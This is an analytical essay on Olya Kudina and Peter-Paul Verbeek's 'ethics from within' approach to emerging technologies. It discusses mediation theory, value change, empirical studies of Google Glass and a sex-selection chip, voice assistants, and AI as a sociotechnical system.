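# Olya Kudina's "ethics from within" approach to emerging technologies

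## Verbeek's mediation theory and the problem of judging new technologies

Ethics from within is an approach in the philosophy of technology that starts from people's actual or expected dealings with a technology. Its practitioners reflect on the ethics of a technology as it is being designed and used, instead of judging it by fixed outside criteria. The approach rests on the claim that a technology can help change the values by which people later judge it, so a verdict reached before anyone has used it may rely on values that its users no longer share.

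The philosopher Olya Kudina developed the approach with Peter-Paul Verbeek, who supervised Kudina's doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, *The technological mediation of morality* (2019). Kudina is an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology and is particularly interested in the ethics of artificial intelligence, according to the profile *Olya Kudina* published by 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities. The approach is named after Kudina and Verbeek's *Ethics from Within* (2019), an article about Google's computerised glasses. Kudina's book *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023) gives the fullest account of it.

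### Mediation theory and the ultrasound scan

Kudina's approach starts from Verbeek's mediation theory, which grew out of the work of the American philosopher Don Ihde. Ihde came from phenomenology, the study of how the world appears to people in experience. Earlier phenomenologists had mostly opposed science and technology, which they thought estranged people from reality. Ihde dropped this general criticism and examined particular devices. In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, Verbeek (2008) gives the example of radio telescopes, which detect radiation that no eye can see and convert it into a visible image. Astronomers can see the radiation only through this image, so they have no original view to compare it with.

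Verbeek added the stronger claim that technologies help shape both what the world is for someone and who that person is in relation to it, rather than just passing signals between a person and a world that were already complete before they met. Technological mediation is this shaping of how people perceive, act in and interpret their world. Moral mediation is the role technologies play in shaping people's moral perceptions, decisions and actions.

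The worked example is obstetric ultrasound. At the time, Dutch clinics offered pregnant women two routine scans. In the first, between the tenth and twelfth week, the examiner dated the pregnancy and measured the thickness of the fetus's neck fold. Doctors use this measurement, usually together with a blood test, to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. In the second, at twenty weeks, the examiner checked the fetus's whole body for defects. Both scans took place early enough for a woman to consider abortion, which Dutch law allowed under certain conditions until the twenty-fourth week.

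A fetus of eleven weeks measures about 8.5 centimetres and weighs 30 grams, yet on the ultrasound screen it looks as big as a newborn. It also appears to float in space, with no sign of the woman carrying it. Once the scan shows the sex, the parents can start using a name. Verbeek argues that all this leads them to see the fetus as a separate person. The examiner's measurements also make the fetus a patient, with risks that doctors must monitor.

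The parents' own position changes too. If a scan can reveal a defect while abortion is still legal, a birth defect becomes something they could have prevented, and expecting a child turns into choosing one. Where nearly everybody accepts the scan, declining it is also a choice, and other people may call it irresponsible. Verbeek thinks ultrasound can influence parents in either direction. Seeing a small person may strengthen their attachment and discourage abortion, while news of a defect may encourage it. In both cases they now have to make a decision, even though many of them only wanted to see the baby.

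Verbeek based this analysis largely on other scholars' research, and the evidence about what parents see is firmer than the evidence about what they do. The neck measurement gives only a probability. Certainty requires amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, which Verbeek says carries a miscarriage risk of about 1 in 250. Verbeek infers how much parents want to rule out Down's syndrome from their willingness to take that risk. Verbeek also claims that the twenty-week scan appears to have increased abortions for lesser defects such as a harelip, but the only support for this is a 2006 item in the newspaper *Trouw*.

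### Why a scanner is not a moral agent

In the book *Moralizing Technology* (2011), Verbeek concluded from such cases that moral agency belongs to people and things jointly, a view other philosophers resisted. His reasoning was challenged in a 2012 symposium on the book, which opens with Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*. Philosophers usually require a moral agent to be able to form intentions and to be free to carry them out. Verbeek reinterprets both requirements. He argues that people form intentions based on how they perceive a situation, and that devices help shape that perception. Freedom, for him, is the ability to take up a relation to the things that influence us, and does not require the absence of influence. A scanner lacks this ability and cannot bear responsibility, but because people never decide in isolation from their devices,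 Verbeek does not locate moral agency in humans alone.

Two of the commentators thought this went too far. Martin Peterson objected that the Matterhorn also shapes its climbers' experience, yet nobody counts a mountain as part of a moral agent. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft, saw a fallacy of division, which credits a part with what only the whole can do, as if a person's leg could think because the person can. Verbeek replied that a thing can share in moral agency without being a moral agent, and returned to the example of ultrasound. No one developed it to change abortion practice, so its makers' intentions cannot fully explain the new responsibility that parents bear. Once designers see that their products have such effects, they also bear more responsibility than before.

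Much of this disagreement is about the word "agency", and ethics from within does not depend on how it is resolved. The case for the approach requires only that technological mediation is real and that ethicists have tended to ignore it, and Van de Poel agrees with both points.

### The ethicist as participant

If devices already play a part in moral decisions, the ethicist's job changes. In *Accompanying Technology*, Verbeek (2010) describes two earlier shifts in the field. In an "empirical turn", philosophers began to study actual technologies but tended to lose their predecessors' political engagement. An "ethical turn" around 2000 restored that engagement, but it often separated technology from society again, with the ethicist assessing what society needed protection from. Verbeek proposed replacing this "technology assessment" with "technology accompaniment".

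Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, contrasts two roles for the ethicist. In the older model, the ethicist is a border guard who decides which technologies may come in, which presupposes a border between people and technology. If technology has always helped to make people what they are, opposing it makes about as much sense as opposing gravity or language. Verbeek's ethicist takes an active part in the work and brings in perspectives that others might miss. This ethicist asks how people can live well with a technology, not just whether it is acceptable.

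Verbeek draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's lecture "What is Enlightenment?" to explain how a participant can criticise a situation from inside it. Immanuel Kant had looked for the conditions under which anyone may legitimately use reason. Foucault wanted a more worldly kind of critique, in which the critic asks how much of what people regard as universal and necessary is accidental and could be different. He called this a "limit attitude". The critic cannot leave the situation but can examine its limits and what produced it. Applied to technology, this means that technologies have already shaped the frameworks from which people criticise them, but a critic can recognise that influence, examine its quality and ask whether it could be otherwise. Verbeek borrowed the concept of accompaniment from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, and wrote of accompanying technology "from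 within" six years before the phrase appeared in the title of his article with Kudina.

Under this programme, designers can try to foresee how a product will influence people, assess whether that influence is good, and sometimes design it deliberately, as road engineers do with speed bumps. Verbeek promises only an "educated guess" about the future. The aim is to govern technology, which means giving some direction to a development that people do not control. Verbeek distinguishes this sharply from steering it. People can still reject a technology on this view, though critics dispute whether the approach supplies a standard for doing so.

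### From decisions to values

Kudina accepts most of this but finds it incomplete. In Kudina's view, the ultrasound case convincingly illustrates moral mediation but does not explain how it comes about. A larger gap is that Verbeek had studied how technologies shape moral perceptions and decisions, but had not asked what happens to the values people bring to those decisions. Kudina's thesis is that technologies also help to shape what those values mean.

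The contraceptive pill shows the difference. Someone who asked around 1960 whether the pill was acceptable might well have judged it by a norm that tied sex to marriage and procreation. The pill gave women a reliable way to have sex without conceiving, and as its use spread, couples made different decisions. Verbeek's concept of moral mediation covers that change, but the norm itself also weakened, as fewer people thought that sex needed the prospect of children to be legitimate. Feminism and the decline of the churches also contributed, but the pill helped to undermine a standard that its early critics had used against it.

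Kudina calls such shifts value dynamism, meaning that what a value means, or which side of it matters, changes as people deal with a technology. The value itself usually survives. One of Kudina's examples is Amazon's Ring, a doorbell with a camera. Companies tend to present privacy as a person's control over their own information. That definition does not cover the privacy of passers-by, which owners face when their doorbell films the street. Some owners respond by changing the settings or switching the camera on only at certain times, though Kudina gives no figures for how many. In joint work, Kudina and van de Poel distinguish value dynamism from two larger processes. In value adaptation, a whole society reorders its priorities, as Europeans did when they came to want a legal right to have online traces of themselves removed. In value emergence, a new value such as sustainability gains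 recognition because the old ones no longer suffice.

This only makes sense if values can change through use, and Kudina draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey to support that idea. Dewey described values as "ends-in-view", aims that guide action and that people revise according to how the action turns out. In his example, a doctor brings to every examination a general idea of health formed from many earlier cases, but works out what health means for each patient from that patient's history and condition. On this view, values are stable enough to start from but remain open to correction.

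Kudina looks for value dynamism in appropriation, the process by which people take up a technology, make sense of it and fit it into their lives. Sociologists who study how households "domesticate" new devices already used the term, but typically for a process that began when someone bought a device and took it home. Kudina distinguishes practical appropriation, which happens in use, from projective appropriation, which happens in imagination. Long before people can use a technology, they form a view of it from promotional videos, news reports and other people's fears, and in doing so reveal what they care about. An ethicist can therefore begin work before the technology is widely available.

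Moral hermeneutics is the most general of Kudina's terms. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and Kudina uses "moral hermeneutics" to describe how people work out what is morally meaningful, a process that technologies and culture help shape. Value dynamism is one result of this process. Kudina also uses the term to criticize earlier mediation theory, which focused so much on devices that it gave less attention to the people interpreting them and the traditions they interpret from.

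Others had argued before Kudina that morality changes with technology. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra had written about technomoral change, the joint evolution of morality and technology. He and Arie Rip had also described how new technologies disturb moral routines that people normally follow without noticing. Kudina thinks this emphasis on disturbance is too narrow because, even without a crisis, a technology can confirm what people already value or make a new moral practice possible.

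### The Collingridge dilemma, twice over

In 1980 David Collingridge described a problem for anyone who wants to control technology. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are known, society has come to depend on the technology, which makes it hard to steer.

*Ethics from Within* extends the dilemma to values. At the early stage, people also don't know the standards by which they will eventually judge the technology, because the technology may change those standards. Better forecasts of its effects would therefore not be enough. A regulator in 1960 who could forecast exactly how many women would take the pill would still have had to decide whose sexual morality to use in judging that number.

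Kudina and Verbeek were dissatisfied with two existing responses to this problem. Some ethicists write technomoral scenarios, stories about how a technology and the morality around it might develop together, which Kudina and Verbeek consider too speculative to be reliable. Others treat the introduction of a technology as a social experiment and regulate it as they learn, which Kudina and Verbeek think gives up on anticipating its implications. Kudina and Verbeek instead propose studying how people interpret a technology as it arrives, and drawing from that a "modest and empirically informed form of anticipation".

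Put together from Verbeek's and Kudina's texts, the argument for working from within runs as follows:

1. Technologies in use help to shape what people perceive, decide and feel responsible for.
2. They also help to shape what people take their values to mean.
3. So a judgement that relies only on today's understanding of a value may misjudge a technology that will alter that understanding.
4. Waiting until the new understanding has settled is no solution, because by then the technology is hard to change.
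5. Nobody can step outside all technological influence to find a standard that it has not touched.
6. People's values, and the first shifts in them, become visible when they appropriate a technology, in practice or in imagination.
7. Therefore ethicists should begin from those dealings and keep reflecting alongside design and use.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that no standard untouched by technology is available. Without it, an ethicist could accept everything about mediation and shifting values and still judge new technologies by a fixed principle. Verbeek supports this claim with philosophical argument, drawing on Foucault. The claim that shifts in values show up while people are still making sense of a technology is instead empirical, and Kudina and Verbeek investigated it by studying the public reaction to Google Glass.

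## The Google Glass study and how it anticipates changes in values

Google Glass was a small computer that people wore like glasses. It had a screen above the right eye and a camera that could take a picture when the wearer blinked. In 2013 Google began selling it to a limited group of testers, mostly in the United States, whom it called Explorers. Some businesses soon declared themselves "Glass-free zones" because they worried about their customers' privacy.

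Google treated privacy as control over information. Glass automatically copied every recording to Google's servers, and the wearer decided who else could see it. To protect everyone else, Google relied on the wearer's judgement and on signs that Glass was recording, such as a lit screen. Data protection authorities thought these signs were insufficient. In 2014 Google issued an etiquette guide that told Explorers to ask permission before recording people and not to be "creepy or rude". Kudina suspected that people who objected to Glass on privacy grounds were concerned about more than control over information, and she looked for evidence in what they wrote online.

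### What the commenters meant by privacy

The technology website Mashable had published its own guide to Glass etiquette in May 2013, a satirical video of less than two minutes in which people wore Glass on a date and in the toilet, and looked things up during conversations. It drew more than 1.4 million views. So few people owned Glass that interviewing users was impractical, so Kudina studied the comments under the video instead.

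Between April and June 2014 there were 2,064 comments. Kudina went through them by hand, discarded advertisements, strings of symbols and very short reactions, and kept 96 that discussed uses of Glass. She then coded these, labelling each passage by the concern it raised and grouping the labels into themes. A concern counted as a theme only if it appeared in at least ten separate instances, though Kudina also gave weight to single comments that fitted no pattern.

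Many commenters worried about data. One thought it was stupid to hand your private life to a "data-hungry company like Google". Another replied that Facebook and YouTube already had everyone's information, so anyone who was that worried should leave the internet altogether. Other comments pointed to different ideas of privacy, and Kudina analysed four of these in detail.

Privacy of communication concerns the attention people expect from each other in conversation. One commenter asked who would want to guess whether the other person was "really paying attention" or looking at a message. Wearers had to watch the screen and tap or talk to the device, so the person opposite could not tell whether they were listening, reading or filming. Better control over recordings would not solve this problem, because the conversation suffers even when the camera is off.

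Privacy as limited access to the self concerns a boundary around the body, even in places shared with strangers. One commenter dreaded sitting in a gym sauna when "some GlassHole" walked in. Others threatened to hit anyone who pointed the device at them.

To illustrate the privacy of experience and memories, Kudina quotes a commenter who asked, "How about going dirtbiking. . .and *not* showing it to the entire internet?" Kudina interprets such remarks as a wish to form good memories without broadcasting them. Google's definition of privacy would not count this as a problem, since the wearer controls the recording and chooses to share it.

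The last of the four is privacy in public space. When one commenter wanted Glass banned because anybody could film them in the street, another replied sarcastically, "Because there is an expectation of privacy out in public right?" Kudina thinks people do expect some privacy in public. They rely on strangers to look past them, which sociologists call civil inattention. People can usually tell when someone is filming with a phone, but they might not notice when a Glass wearer is filming.

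These distinctions matter for design because an engineer who thinks of privacy only as control over data will improve the sharing settings, which doesn't help the person in the sauna. Kudina also concludes that what people mean by privacy changes in relation to Glass, but the comments don't establish this. They come from one period, with no earlier comments for comparison, and nobody followed the commenters to see whether their views shifted. The commenters may have had different ideas of privacy before Glass. Kudina cites research by Steijn and Vedder, who found that young and old people already understand privacy differently.

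The interpretation is also open to doubt. Kudina expected to find several meanings of privacy and acknowledges reading the value into comments that do not mention it. The remark about dirt biking could just as well be a complaint about showing off. The video made fun of Glass wearers, which probably influenced what people wrote beneath it. Most commenters had probably never worn the device, though at least one had, and described being careful about where they wore it in the American South. The others' comments show how people imagined life with Glass, which Kudina calls projective appropriation, but not how using it affected their values.

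Kudina is open about much of this, calling the study a "proof of principle" and making no claim that the sample is representative.

### Interviews about a sex selection chip

Online comments show what people concluded but not how they reached those conclusions. For the next study, Kudina therefore used interpretative phenomenological analysis, an interview method from psychology. A researcher talks at length with a few people about something that matters to them and transcribes the interviews word for word. The researcher then makes notes and identifies themes in one transcript at a time before looking for patterns across the group. Because the researcher is interpreting how participants make sense of their own experience, the researcher publishes excerpts so that readers can check the interpretation.

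Verbeek recommended conversation analysis, which examines how speakers take turns, assign blame and claim the right to be believed. Kudina disagreed because that method focuses on how people talk, whereas studying appropriation requires knowing what they think about the technology.

The test case was a chip for choosing a child's sex by sorting sperm before conception. Dutch researchers had developed the chip to analyse sperm, but in principle it could also separate sperm with an X chromosome from those with a Y, which are slightly lighter. Existing sperm sorting costs $1,300 to $3,400 per attempt and gives the desired sex in 75 to 85 percent of cases. Testing embryos after in vitro fertilisation is 99 percent certain but costs $18,000 to $25,000. One writer imagined that the chip might cost 12.95 at a drugstore. The researchers had no plans to sell it for sex selection, which many countries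 prohibit without a medical reason.

Kudina interviewed seven Dutch adults, four men and three women aged 26 to 56, from four provinces. Five themes emerged: good parenthood, the relation between sex and gender, pressure towards perfection, naturalness, and freedom of choice. All seven talked about parenthood. They thought parents should accept the child they get, and feared that parents who had chosen a girl or a boy would expect the child to behave like one. Most did not want the chip introduced. In a 1996 survey for the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch technology assessment body, 78 percent of respondents condemned sex selection for non-medical reasons. Seven interviews are far too few to update that figure, but the participants gave reasons that a survey would miss.

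The most interesting disagreement was about freedom of choice. Three participants compared the chip with assisted dying. Paul (all the names are pseudonyms) argued that if people may choose to end their lives, they should also be allowed to choose their child's sex. Matthias and Hendriks supported free choice about one's own life, but pointed out that sex selection is a choice about someone else, who does not exist yet and cannot be asked. Lucy was reluctant to forbid it but thought it best to have "as little choice about what you're getting as a child as possible".

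Kudina takes this as evidence that the participants were redefining the scope of liberalism in response to the chip. The interviews support this better than the comments support the equivalent claim about Glass, because a reader can see someone apply a principle to a new case and find that they want to limit the principle. Still, a single interview can't show whether Hendriks changed his idea of liberalism or spelled out one he already had.

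The best example of change over time is Hendriks's story about his parents, who are Christian dairy farmers. They at first refused to use sex selection on their cows because it would mean "messing up God's plan". After his father got a third male calf in a row, they tried it once, and then again. Actual use of the technology seems to have weakened their moral objection. But Hendriks told the story from memory, and his parents may have kept their idea of God's plan and decided that they needed the money.

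### Scenarios, social experiments and forecasts

Kudina's studies compete with two established ways of dealing with the Collingridge dilemma, and the people behind them have different aims.

Swierstra developed technomoral scenarios with Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink. They were interested in "soft impacts", changes in habits, responsibilities and values that policymakers tend to ignore because they are hard to measure. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, describes their procedure in three steps. The scenario writers first describe the technology and the current moral beliefs and rules around it. They then use patterns from past controversies to work out what people are likely to argue about. Finally, they judge which resolution is most plausible and write a story based on it. One of their scenarios follows the ethics of medical experiments on human beings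 in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030.

A scenario is meant to make people reflect now, so it can succeed even if none of its events happen. Kudina and Verbeek's complaint about reliability is therefore somewhat irrelevant. Kudina's better objection is that scenario writers imagine the results of moral change without studying how it comes about. Interviews could give these writers evidence to work from.

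Van de Poel doubts that anyone can predict a technology's social effects well enough to guide decisions. Nobody foresaw all the effects of smartphones, or the risks that became apparent at the Fukushima nuclear plant. He also thinks scenarios can distract people from real problems and leave them unprepared for surprises. He therefore proposes treating the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society, and sets sixteen conditions for doing so responsibly. Among other things, the experimenters should contain the risks, scale up gradually and be willing to stop. They should also inform the people involved and let them withdraw.

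Kudina answers that even a careful experimenter needs some idea of what to look out for. That seems right, and a study of appropriation could help provide it. But van de Poel's conditions also reveal a problem that the Glass study does not. The Explorers had volunteered to test Glass, while the people they filmed had never agreed to take part and had no way to withdraw. One can see this problem without knowing how the meaning of privacy will develop.

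Philip Brey, a philosopher at Twente, puts more trust in forecasting. His anticipatory technology ethics examines a technology at three levels: the technology in general, the devices that people may build with it, and the particular uses of those devices. Engineers explain the technology, and ethicists use forecasting studies and expert panels to project the devices and uses, then assess them for moral problems.

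Brey criticises scenario writers for predicting what people will argue about instead of asking what deserves concern. The public may overlook a serious problem because a device is hard to understand, or argue over a problem that rests on a misunderstanding. His criticism applies equally to the Glass study, since the commenters could only raise problems they had noticed. Kudina and Verbeek could reply that Brey's own moral principles may shift as the technology spreads, but they would still need a way to find the problems that the public misses.

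### The claim to arrive "just in time"

Kudina argues that an appropriation study can be done "just in time", instead of too early or too late, because it takes place while people are already discussing or trying a technology but before it has spread.

The Glass comments came early enough to fit this description, but the results did not. Google withdrew Glass for redesign in 2015, and Kudina and Verbeek's article did not appear until 2019. Kudina acknowledges that interviews are also slow, because the researcher has to do most of the analysis by hand and may first need to review the existing ethical debate. Regulators and angry members of the public had already told Google that bystanders objected to being filmed. Kudina suggests that the findings could have helped with a redesign, but does not report that anyone used them for one. She also says in the book that she does not outline how this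 escape from the Collingridge dilemma would work in practice, and leaves that to a later study.

Another objection is that the method is itself speculative and only shifts the speculation to the participants. Kudina replies that the researcher focuses on how people reinterpret their values as they talk, which is happening in the present, and doesn't treat their guesses as forecasts. The researcher can use these present shifts, together with existing practices and debates, to draw "modest" conclusions about how values may change. Kudina accepts that some of the anticipated changes will never happen and that many other changes will come as a surprise.

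I don't think this fully answers the charge. A researcher who only describes how people reason today avoids speculation but doesn't anticipate anything. To anticipate a change in values, the researcher has to claim that some of today's reinterpretations will last or spread, and neither study offers a way to tell which ones will.

Other philosophers have debated the same step. Alfred Nordmann warned that talk about the future can make one outcome look inevitable, distract people from what is already happening and give them an illusion of control. Defenders of anticipation have replied that people can use it to examine the hopes and assumptions in today's visions of the future, as well as to predict. Kudina's studies do the former well, but she also claims more for them, which leaves them open to Nordmann's warning.

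More recently, Jon Rueda and colleagues identified an "anticipatory gap" in their work on genome editing. One of the co-authors explains in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Mind the Anticipatory Gap* that people who try to govern a technology in advance consider technical forecasts, ethical concerns and public opinion, but neglect the possibility that future generations will hold different moral views. This supports Kudina and Verbeek's statement of the problem, but it also shows how much remains to be solved, because interviews record people's current views. Melanie, another of the seven participants, said that in twenty years she might find it completely normal to choose a child's sex. She recognised that her values could change, but this doesn't show whether they will.

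### Camera glasses after Google Glass

Google brought Glass back in 2017 as a device for companies and stopped selling it in 2023. *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans* (Klosowski, 2026) describes a decade of mostly failed smart glasses before Meta's products moved beyond a niche. Meta's manufacturing partner reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025 (Collins, 2026, *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me*). The disputes over these glasses offer a rough check on whether the concerns in the 2014 comments lasted.

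Several of the worries that commenters raised about Google Glass have parallels in later events. CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* reports that a woman secretly filmed with Meta's glasses complained that "I had no say", which is close to what the commenters feared about public space. A case in Boston resembles the worry about the sauna. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 witnesses told police a man had used camera sunglasses to record children at a public spray pool, where parents were changing them behind towels. The man has pleaded not guilty to charges of photographing children. That October, European data protection regulators published a text on smart glasses and bystanders.

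Etiquette is also still unsettled. Bell (2026), in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, reports that online criticism is affecting whether people wear the glasses. There are bans again, although TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons* calls them a patchwork that won't fix the problem. The fear of a data-hungry company also remains, because human contractors can review footage that wearers send to Meta's AI, according to Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026). The commenters' worry about memory is less prominent in these disputes, which are mainly about filming other people and handling the footage.

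In 2014 a commenter could advise people to be on their guard around a stranger wearing Glass, because they would recognise it, but Meta's glasses now look like ordinary sunglasses. Glasses can now also help a wearer find out who a stranger is. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's glasses with a face search engine and public databases, and obtained strangers' names and home addresses, as Collins describes. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that Meta had put a dormant face recognition system into the app for its glasses. Meta removed it a day later, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). Kudina wrote that Glass threatened anonymity in public, but none of the comments in the published excerpts mentions face recognition. Brey's criticism would lead one to expect this kind of omission.

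So the Glass study was fairly good at identifying concerns that would last. This makes it harder to claim that the study anticipated a change in values, because people in 2026 seem to object to hidden cameras for much the same reasons as in 2014. Kudina could answer that value dynamism includes cases where a technology leads people to reaffirm values they already held. But if value dynamism covers both change and continuity, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

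News reports are also a poor measure of what most people think, and millions of buyers evidently don't mind wearing a camera. A better test would be to code comments about Meta's glasses in the same way and compare them with the original 96. If the meaning of privacy has changed, the themes should differ in ways that a change of device or audience cannot explain.

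## Voice assistants and other artificial intelligence

In the studies of Google Glass and the sex selection chip, Kudina recorded how people interpreted technologies that hardly any of them had used. She still needed a general model of how a device, its user and the surrounding culture together produce meaning. She develops one in her book, using the example of voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, which many people already had at home by then.

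### The hermeneutic lemniscate

A lemniscate is a curve shaped like a sideways figure eight (∞). Kudina places the person in one loop, the social and cultural world in the other, and the technology where the loops cross. Meaning passes from the person through the technology to the world, and back through the technology to the person.

The model combines two theories of interpretation that Kudina considers incomplete. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer described understanding as a circle. People approach anything new with expectations that come from their upbringing, experience and morality. Gadamer called these "prejudices", in the old sense of judgements made in advance. Each encounter can correct these expectations, which people then bring to the next one, so understanding is never finished. But Gadamer's circle links a person directly to the world, without any technology in between.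 When someone asks a smart speaker for a song, his account covers the listener and the artist but leaves out the device, even though the listener has to phrase the request in a certain way and say it clearly in a fairly quiet room.

In Ihde's scheme, a person interprets a world that a technology presents. Kudina objects that this explains how a device affects what someone perceives, but not how those perceptions then change the person. Verbeek had added that people and technologies shape each other, but he did not explain how the influence gets back to the person. Kudina therefore combines Ihde's account of the device's role with Gadamer's account of how interpretation changes the interpreter.

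Kudina's example is a person asking a smart speaker for the local news. The person says the wake word, chooses a station and gives a clear command. The speaker combines this request with its default settings, the person's location and its databases. The news item has its own slant, and it reaches the listener in a voice that is female by default on many devices, in a chatty or formal style, and over a good or bad internet connection. The listener forms a provisional understanding of both the news and the speaker, and brings it to the next request.

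That understanding can change even if the device stays the same. Kudina imagines parents who let a smart speaker tell their child bedtime stories, then hear a news report about privacy and take the speaker out of the bedroom.

The lemniscate is most useful for deciding where to look. A researcher can start with the person, the device or the culture, for instance by asking why households in Asia might adopt voice assistants faster than households in Europe. The model doesn't specify which influence will matter most in a particular case, so it can explain the parents' decision afterwards but could not have predicted it.

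### What voice assistants do to perceptions, actions and values

Kudina argues that voice assistants influence people's moral perceptions, actions and values. The evidence comes from other researchers' studies, which Kudina interprets using the lemniscate.

The main example concerning perceptions is the female voice. In 2017 the journalist Leah Fessler tested how assistants responded to sexual harassment and found that they often gave playful or evasive answers. When she told Siri it was hot, it joked that she said that to all the virtual assistants. In a 2019 UNESCO report, West, Kraut and Chew argued that such assistants spread gender bias and make women the voice of "servility and dumb mistakes". Companies may have chosen female voices simply because they thought users would be more comfortable with them. Kudina argues that the manner of an answer, as well as its content, can carry a moral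 message. This is plausible, but Fessler tested how the assistants behaved, and it would take a study of their owners to find out whether the owners came to think differently about women.

The example for actions is privacy. A smart speaker has to keep its microphone on to detect the wake word. In 2018, the designers of Project Alias created an alternative to accepting the privacy risk or doing without the device, which people often assume are the only choices. They built a cover that sits on top of the speaker and feeds it white noise so that it cannot pick up conversation. The noise stops only when someone says a wake word that the owner has chosen. Other people unplug their speakers at certain times of day. These cases show people acting on a value in a new way because of a device, though Kudina doesn't report how common such behaviour is.

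Kudina's boldest claim is about values, specifically what people regard as good communication. Voice assistants of that period worked best with short commands and ignored pleasantries. They also had trouble with accents, and some non-native English speakers blamed their own English for the errors and began planning their sentences. Kudina cites research by Ureta and colleagues, who found that the devices' short waiting times, interruptions and mishearings negatively affected children's speech. Wiederhold worried that children would learn to expect instant gratification. Bonfert and colleagues built an assistant that objected to rude commands, and in 2018 Amazon tried out a children's version of its Echo speaker that encouraged "please" and "thank you".

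Burton and Gaskin, whom Kudina cites, complicate this argument because they found that adults who barked orders at an assistant were no less polite to other people. Their suggestion that children might be more susceptible, because their habits are less settled, is a conjecture. The studies of children cover how they speak and what they expect, but a child can pick up bad habits without any change in what the family means by good communication. Amazon's politeness feature suggests that parents kept their old standard and wanted the device to meet it. Kudina raises a better question about that feature when she asks whether parents should delegate the teaching of manners to a machine at all.

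The evidence is therefore strongest for actions and weakest for values, and the claim about values is Kudina's main addition to Verbeek's theory.

### From a local reinterpretation to a new value

Even a clear reinterpretation of a value in one household would not explain how a whole society changes its values. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, address this with a theory based on Dewey. They distinguish three meanings of "value" in Dewey: a person's immediate reaction to a situation, the result of thinking it through, and a general idea that people carry over from earlier situations and partly share.

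The process begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. If their immediate reaction conflicts with the general values they bring to the situation, they start an inquiry. They try out existing values as hypotheses, and reinterpret or replace those that don't help. On this account, a technology affects values indirectly. It creates unsettling situations, and people may change their values while working out how to deal with them.

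Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate value dynamism, adaptation and emergence with a simple case. Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread. Jane is so hungry that she wants them all, but she also believes in sharing. She concludes that it would be fair to take three, because Bob is less hungry. Jane has reinterpreted justice for this one lunch, which is value dynamism. Value adaptation would occur if she and many others kept reaching similar conclusions, and their society came to understand justice as distribution according to need instead of equal shares. Value emergence would occur in a society that had no idea of justice, if repeated quarrels over food led people to try sharing and eventually to treat it as a general value.

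An example from AI is explainability, the idea that people should be able to understand why a system produced a particular result. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (Van de Poel, 2022), a summary of the joint article, describes it as a new value that people articulated in response to the opaqueness of machine learning. Because these systems derive patterns from data instead of following only rules that developers wrote, even the developers may be unable to explain a given result. A person can receive a correct decision and still object that nobody can give a reason for it.

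Whether this is value emergence is debatable, and van de Poel himself calls explainability only "somewhat" new. People expected judges and officials to give reasons long before machine learning, so one could equally describe explainability as an old value adapted to a new kind of decision. Van de Poel and Kudina similarly concede that their example of value adaptation, the right to be forgotten, might be one of the other two kinds of value change, partly because a British law of 1974 already allowed some offenders to leave their convictions behind. The classification depends on how broadly one defines the earlier value.

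Van de Poel and Kudina count the new meanings of privacy around Google Glass as dynamism if they remained specific to Glass, and as adaptation if they spread to the general debate about privacy. This distinction matters for ethics from within because Kudina's studies could not show which reinterpretations would spread. Because AI may raise moral problems that call for new values, van de Poel suggests that engineers could design AI systems so that people can adjust them later.

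### The welfare claimant who never uses the algorithm

The lemniscate starts most naturally with someone who uses a device, but much AI affects people who never use it. In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) consider an algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud. They argue that examining the algorithm alone is not enough to tell whether such a system is fair.

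Part of the problem is technical. Researchers have proposed several mathematical measures of fairness that conflict with each other, and choosing between them requires knowing who is most vulnerable to a wrong decision. But even a well-chosen measure would not make the system fair on its own, because the outcome also depends on whether civil servants may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether their superiors care more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can submit further evidence and appeal to someone independent.

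Kudina and van de Poel treat AI as a sociotechnical system made up of technologies, people and institutions, meaning the formal and informal rules that govern how people deal with each other. Because AI can adapt to its surroundings without a person changing it, the system also includes artificial agents and the technical rules that regulate how those agents interact. On this view, designers should sometimes change an appeals procedure instead of the software. Ethical guidelines and good design are also insufficient, and Kudina and van de Poel conclude that dealing with AI "requires politics".

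One of the papers that Kudina and van de Poel introduce, by Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax agency used an AI system that wrongly classified many citizens as high-risk. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose warning officials when they have reason to doubt a system's output.

This view of AI corrects a weakness in the earlier studies. A welfare claimant may not know the algorithm exists, and so cannot appropriate it, even in imagination. Interviewing the civil servants who use it would show how they interpret fairness, but their interpretation could be part of the problem. An ethicist who starts from people's dealings with this technology would also have to include those who encounter it only through a letter demanding money.

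### Language models and democracy

Politics has since become a central theme of Kudina's research. De Jonge Akademie, the Dutch academy for younger scholars that she joined in March 2024, says her research focuses on how AI influences democracy and could strengthen it. According to TU Delft's *AI DeMoS Lab*, the lab's researchers study how AI affects both the practice of democracy and people's understanding of it, and they plan to examine deepfakes and trust, and whether chatbots can improve representation. TU Delft also lists among the lab's research a doctoral project on adversarial machine learning for democracy and privacy, for which Kudina is the daily supervisor.

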